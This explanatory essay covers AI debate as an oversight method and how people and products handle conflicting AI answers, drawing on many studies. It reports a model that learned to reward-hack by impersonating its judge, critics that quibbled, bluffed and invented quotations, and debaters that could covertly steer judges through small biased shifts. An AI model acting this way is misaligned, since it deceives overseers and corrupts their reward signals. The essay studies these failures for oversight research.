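In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument and doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

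A debate can also settle questions the judge could never work through. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

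That result does not show whether training produces such players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should focus on what models can learn. In the 2018 paper's small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Errors that neither side can find

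A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the mistake it knows is there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

Under the revised rules, Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Suppose Alice says a program works and divides it into 100 parts, one of which contains a bug that neither debater can locate. Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being correct, and Alice can't show that any of these figures is wrong. If the parts fail independently, these figures give only a 37% chance that all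 100 work, so the judge has no reason to accept the program.

The new rules can also reject good programs. Bob could give the same figures for a program with no bugs, and Alice would lose if her argument needed every part to be certain. She needs an argument that still holds if the probabilities change slightly, such as a set of overlapping tests that would still be convincing if a few were unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with such an argument can win. An honest Bob can win on average against a false claim without much more computation than Alice uses. Their 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of this stability.

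### Assigned and real disagreement

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees that someone argues for the truth, but the debate no longer shows whether the models disagree. Two copies of a model can have a lively debate about whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, even if the model is certain that it does. A judge who doesn't know that the researchers assigned the sides may wrongly conclude that the question is unsettled.

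Models can have trouble arguing an assigned side. In a 2026 experiment described below, researchers had to instruct the debaters to argue consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a model's own view affects how well it argues. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favored. But another model, which compared single arguments without knowing which side the debater favored, rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

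The result supports the hope that sincere arguments have an advantage, but sincerity helps the judge only if the model's view is correct. If both debaters favor the same wrong answer, the one assigned to defend it has the advantage. When debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second. And when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the models, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own.

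### Experiments with human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early success. Two debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time unaided, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

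The debaters in this experiment held the evidence, so judges had a lot to gain from listening to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Other participants questioned a single adviser instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

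| What the participants did | Before | After debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
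| Majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains from reading a debate on the question itself and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the answers of people in the other groups, not from separate experiments. Discussion after the debate added little or nothing.

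The study is good evidence that people learned something from the debates. It is weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser, because the people who read a debate started ten points lower than those with an adviser and finished nine points higher. With about 100 people in each group, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor overseer. A judge's confidence can help show when to trust her answer. Among those who read a debate on the question itself, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in that group.

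### When AI judges benefit

AI judges in the same study had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models changed little, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title overstates the contrast with human judges. All five commercial models were right at least 84% of the time before any debate, a level the human judges never came close to, so the models had fewer mistakes to correct.

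*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic says whether it agrees, with no requirement to object. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with a setup in which the solver defends its solution without a critic. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

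| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in score from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
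| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what each side had written. The critic had to know more than the judge about whether the particular solution was right, and being good at solving the problem wasn't enough.

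The rule is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. But the rule fits the other experiments fairly well. Khan's debaters had read a story the judges hadn't, and Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew more about mirror life than Carro's participants did. The commercial AI judges may already have known most of what the debaters could tell them.

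Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Someone who only wants a more reliable verdict could therefore ask for one independent criticism and skip the rest of the debate.

### Using debate to train a model

Irving proposed debate as a training method, and the strongest evidence for that use comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns from rewards given by another model that judges its work. The first model can learn to earn higher rewards without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

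The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, rewards kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model had learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize the solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop.

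Training also taught the critic to raise minor objections to correct solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If the critic confirmed a correct solution, it could expect no reward, but if it raised a quibble that changed one vote in eight, it received 0.125. The team had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and objected instead to skipped steps or ambiguous wording.

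Without a limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, so the team limited its messages to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, although a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. In that setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. Rebuttals can therefore help in training even though they barely changed the verdicts in Elasky's experiments. All this evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers, and the team says disputes over values may turn out differently.

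### Judges with systematic errors

Debaters trained to win will look for mistakes that a judge makes repeatedly. Random errors are less of a problem, since a debater can't plan around them. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and others, who show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggest a jury of varied judges as a defense. The defense fails if the judges share the weakness the debater exploits.

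Carro and colleagues tested AI juries by giving some members a false belief about the topic and others a true one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven copies that discussed the question without having to agree fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Juries of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

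The juries of copies also dropped correct minority answers more readily than wrong ones. With three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In the mixed juries of three, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The mixed juries also had varied demographic personas, so the different models may not account for all of the difference. The debaters argued for fixed statements and had no training against these juries, so the experiment can't show how well a varied jury would resist debaters that had learned its weaknesses.

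A jury of models similar to the debaters has another disadvantage, because AI judges tend to favor answers from models like themselves.

### What else the judge learns

A debater can win honestly and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater proves it, but from the available evidence it chooses the items that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also comes away suspecting the maintenance crew, whom nobody has had a chance to defend.

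Holland and colleagues analyze a formal version of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are too inaccurate. The reporting side can convey a message by shifting each probability slightly up or down. If it makes T reports and shifts each by Δ, the information it conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it has conveyed the whole message. Shifts too small to be challenged can therefore add up over a long debate.

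Their remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so checking 100 reports together reveals a steady shift a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single report. This gives the judge more to check, and a debater could still steer her in ways that don't push the figures steadily in one direction. A simpler partial remedy for the bridge example is to let the opponent mention relevant evidence the winner left out, even when it doesn't affect the verdict.

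### When a debater should concede

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied debate between models that may change their answers. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two models had independently given different answers and exactly one was right. In a standard debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In the alternative, the two models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 49.2% of the time after the standard debates and 62.1% when the models could switch. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read a separate case from each model, with no exchange between the two.

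The judges contributed little to the better result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never noticed. Always following the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure did. With stronger judges, fixed debate did better by about three points, perhaps because those judges could learn from the conflict. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that the advisers were honest.

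A debater should concede when it has independently checked the other side's answer and found no errors. The judge can give that concession some weight, but only if the critic had nothing to gain or lose by agreeing. In Kenton's training setup, a critic that conceded received no reward, so its objections were weak evidence of an error. If developers rewarded critics for agreeing, their agreement would be equally uninformative. Developers could instead reward a critic for correctly classifying solutions to problems with known answers, and Kenton's team found that a critic could learn to do this. If a debater changes its mind during the exchange, the judge should also see its original answer and the argument that changed it.

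Jiang's questions leave out the most dangerous case, in which both models start with the same mistake. Justin's two copy editors, for example, made the same mistake 10% of the time. A judge who hears only real disagreements never sees those cases, so even if she settles every dispute correctly, at most 90% of the final answers are right.

If a critic had to object every time, the judge would hear objections to the shared mistakes, but also to the 80% of answers that both editors had right. If she wrongly upheld more than one in eight of the objections to those correct answers, she would spoil more answers than she fixed, even if she caught every shared mistake. Khan's human judges, who did unusually well, were wrong about one time in eight. Requiring a critic to object therefore makes most sense where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good answer, as in approving a change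 to a payment system.

The assigned critic must also be able to argue its side well. A critic that shares the other debater's mistake will tend to argue less persuasively for the truth, and it may lack the fact that would settle the matter. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if no one ever reveals the coin. A judge whose debaters share a blind spot has the same problem until she runs the program, consults a record or asks someone who has seen different evidence.

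## How users and products handle conflicting AI answers

People who use AI products can usually follow the advice or ignore it, whereas the judge of a debate has to pick a side. In experiments, people rely more on AI advice when its sources agree and often less when the sources conflict. Relying less on the advice protects them from some wrong answers but also makes them reject some correct ones.

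### Advice from one, three or five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 online workers advice from one or more AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions from short profiles, all on the same question. Some predicted whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each case, the participant made a first prediction, read each AI's prediction and reasons in turn, and then made a final one.

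The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of tests, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their answers. Each tree got 35 of the 50 cases right, but different trees missed different cases.

Participants' first predictions were right 64% of the time. Those with three advisers made more accurate final predictions than those with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but there was no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gain from three advisers may partly reflect better advice, since the majority of three advisers can be right more often than any one of them.

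Tsuchiya and Baba also looked separately at cases where participants' first answers differed from the majority's advice. They measured how often participants switched when the advice was correct, and how often participants kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. The table gives the averages for panels of three.

| Task | Advisers | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right in the end |
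|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Agreed | 90% | 21% | 57% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 60% | 51% |
| Reoffending | Agreed | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 75% | 47% |
| Dating | Agreed | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 65% | 48% |

When the advisers split two to one, participants were much better at keeping correct first answers, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their final answers were no more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers tended to agree on easier cases. Unanimous advice was also more accurate, so following it often made sense.

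With five advisers, participants' accuracy improved on all three tasks when the advisers split four to one, but on none when they split three to two. In those close votes, participants accepted only 22% to 31% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance.

Larger panels split more often even if their members are just as good. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, the chance that at least one disagrees with the others is

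1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 0.9, that is 27% for three advisers, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Sasahara and colleagues assume that people who see more dissent become no more willing, and possibly less willing, to follow correct majorities. They did not test this assumption on people, but it fits how Tsuchiya and Baba's participants responded to splits.

### When agreement carries no information

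Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people trust agreement even when it has nothing to do with accuracy. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

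Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the separate ones. Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. These changes came from cars on which the separate verdicts agreed. Showing conflicting verdicts made no difference to people's decisions.

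Relying more on the AI did little harm here because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Their accuracy ranged from 61.8% with the combined verdict alone to 66.9% with separate verdicts and explanations, while always following the AI would have scored 75%. With a less accurate AI, the same display could have made decisions worse.

Disagreement among AI answers reduced reliance in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment but not in Mishra's, possibly because Mishra's participants always had a combined verdict to follow, while Tsuchiya and Baba's had to work out the majority themselves. If so, users of a product that writes one overall answer may pay little attention to the conflicts it reports.

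### Contradictions people can see

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how people respond to several answers from one model. The researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Each passage named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Participants who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also did better on questions about the text, but this difference appeared only with two passages, not three, and only after adjusting for factors such as how many of the passages were correct.

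In the same study, 57 participants first gave an answer that differed from the one in all their passages, and 54 of them switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 participants adopted the majority answer. They did so about as often when the majority was wrong (11 of 16) as when it was right (27 of 38). One participant was confident in the answer "Germany" because it "came out twice out of the three passages". Conflict among the passages made people less likely to follow the AI, but it did not help them tell which answer was right.

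Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, compared showing one GPT-4 answer with showing ten. They found no significant effect on trust, but with only 19 participants they could have missed one. In interviews, some participants said they had used the extra answers as a cross-check, and another took differing answers as a sign that the model knew a lot. Cross-checking can fail when most of the answers share an error. In the published example of one logic puzzle, where the task is to identify which of three girls has an elder brother, eight of the ten replies give Keira as their first answer, although she is described as the oldest in her family.

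Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied contradictions within a single answer. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but also with its wrong answers, from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

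Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these, from Theta, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation on the screen was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

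Kim and colleagues did not insert these contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation for a correct answer was inconsistent, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have made people reject good advice. A later experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), varied consistency deliberately and again found that people relied less on inconsistent answers. The drop was larger among those who had watched a video presenting language models as machines.

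Sometimes the alternative answers are all defensible, and the right one depends on something only the user knows. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets for a class will cost. The agent finds a real price but assumes that every child lives in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival. If the agent had also shown the price for non-residents, she could have corrected the assumption before buying.

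The researchers tested this idea with 48 people and an agent that analyzed data. Different reasonable ways of analyzing the data led to very different results. Some participants saw only one result, which the researchers had picked because it was extreme. Those who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the middle of the range, but they also reported more mental effort. Seeing nine analyses brought little benefit over seeing three. Few participants thought of other ways to analyze the data on their own, so inviting users to question an answer may not be enough.

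### What these experiments can't show

Most of the participants were laypeople who faced no consequences for wrong decisions. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers, and Kim and colleagues did not tell people whether their answers were right. A doctor who uses the same system for a year can learn which of its models to trust on which illnesses. She can also order a test or ask a colleague when the models conflict. But she may start ignoring warnings if most of them turn out to be false alarms. An experiment lasting less than an hour is unlikely to reveal this.

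### Products that consult several models

In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to three models at once. According to the technology news site CIOL, these might be Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A fourth model, which Thomson Reuters calls the chair, then reads their answers, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes a single answer that marks where the models agree and disagree. At launch, the feature was available on the web to Perplexity Max subscribers.

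If the chair resolves a conflict wrongly, the user may never find out that one of the models had the right answer. The chair may also favor the answer most like its own, as AI judges tend to do.

Microsoft offers a feature with the same name in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. The feature gives the same question to GPT and Claude agents, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each one contributes. Users can check the summary against the originals, but that means reading two long reports.

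Other products make several attempts but show only the merged result. Deep Think, which Google added to the Gemini app in August 2025, explores several ideas in parallel and can combine or revise them before it answers. The user can't tell whether the attempts agreed unless the answer mentions a conflict.

A merged answer is convenient when the user can easily check it, for example by running a program. When checking is hard, separate answers are more useful because they show the user what to check. Products that highlight agreement, such as Model Council, should also tell users how often agreed answers have turned out to be right, because Mishra's participants trusted agreement that meant nothing and models from different companies often share mistakes.

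### MEDLEY in medicine

MEDLEY, the proposal by Abtahi and colleagues for medical systems that preserve disagreement, would go further than these products by showing doctors the training data and known biases of the model behind each opinion. A model trained mostly on patients from one region might recognize diseases common there and miss others, and a doctor who knows this can take it into account.

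In the interview published by Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi contrasts this with Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which, as he describes it, one underlying model plays several specialists. He argues that changing a model's role doesn't remove its training biases. This fits the experiments in which copies of a model gained less from discussion than mixed groups did.

The researchers have built a demonstration of MEDLEY with more than 30 language models and run it on invented cases. Agreement among the models ranged from about 48% on complex conditions to over 90% on well-established diagnoses, and tended to be lower for rare or regional diseases. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean suggested a genetic disease that all the others had missed. The demonstration shows that the system can produce and display different diagnoses, but Abtahi says clinical studies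 are still needed to compare doctors who use MEDLEY with doctors who use a single model or no AI.

These studies would need to test the display as well as the diagnoses. MEDLEY hides minority diagnoses until the doctor asks for them, and it simplifies the display for routine cases with high consensus. If 29 of 30 models agree but the other one is right, the case looks routine and the doctor has little reason to ask. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, although people who did were right more often. Doctors have better reasons to look than those participants did, but a rare and treatable disease may need to appear on the first screen even if only one model suggests it.

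### What developers ask of their models

Most people use a single chatbot, and its developer's guidelines influence how much conflict its replies reveal. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a topic fairly when there are several, particularly those that reliable sources support. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic adds that this doesn't justify false balance, and that Claude should generally speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

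OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It wants models to express uncertainty mainly when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic, by contrast, asks Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, even if Claude's view differs from that of an official scientific body.

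Both approaches depend on the model accurately estimating its own uncertainty. The tests by Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that even reasoning models often fail to do this, so a model could follow either company's guidelines and still give a user no hint that it would have answered differently on another try. Guidelines about viewpoints don't solve this, because they mostly concern disputes among people. Giving the model a summary of several of its sampled answers worked in those tests and could help more.

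### Avoiding false balance

False balance means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when the evidence strongly favors one. Suppose a parent asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link, and the journal that published the 1998 paper behind the scare retracted it. A reply with one paragraph for each side would suggest that the question is open. A better reply would begin by answering no and giving this evidence, then explain why some people still believe there is a link.

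Products that always show two sides are especially likely to make a wrong answer look credible. A judged debate, for example, produces a case for the wrong answer even when neither debater would have chosen it. Giving views space in proportion to their support, as Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest, helps only if the support is measured properly. If nine of ten models say the vaccine doesn't cause autism and one says it does, a parent who sees "9 to 1" might think there is a 10% chance of harm. The evidence that the vaccine is safe comes from studies of children, and the number of models that agree doesn't measure the strength of that evidence.

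When a question is still open, a display can use past results to weight the competing answers. Suppose a hospital has recorded 200 cases in which its four models split three to one, and the majority was right in 160 of them. In a similar new case, the doctor should see the majority's answer marked "80% likely", rather than the 75% that the vote alone might suggest, along with the main reasons on each side. She also needs to know what would settle the question. For the invented patient with chest pain and fever, the display could list familial Mediterranean fever as unlikely but still recommend the genetic test.

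Probability weights don't work for disputes over values. If someone asks whether her city should cap rents, an assistant can estimate how a cap would affect rents and the housing supply, and say how sure it is. It can also report how many residents support a cap. But 70% support doesn't make the policy 70% likely to be right, so the assistant should keep the poll separate from its estimates and explain what each side cares about.
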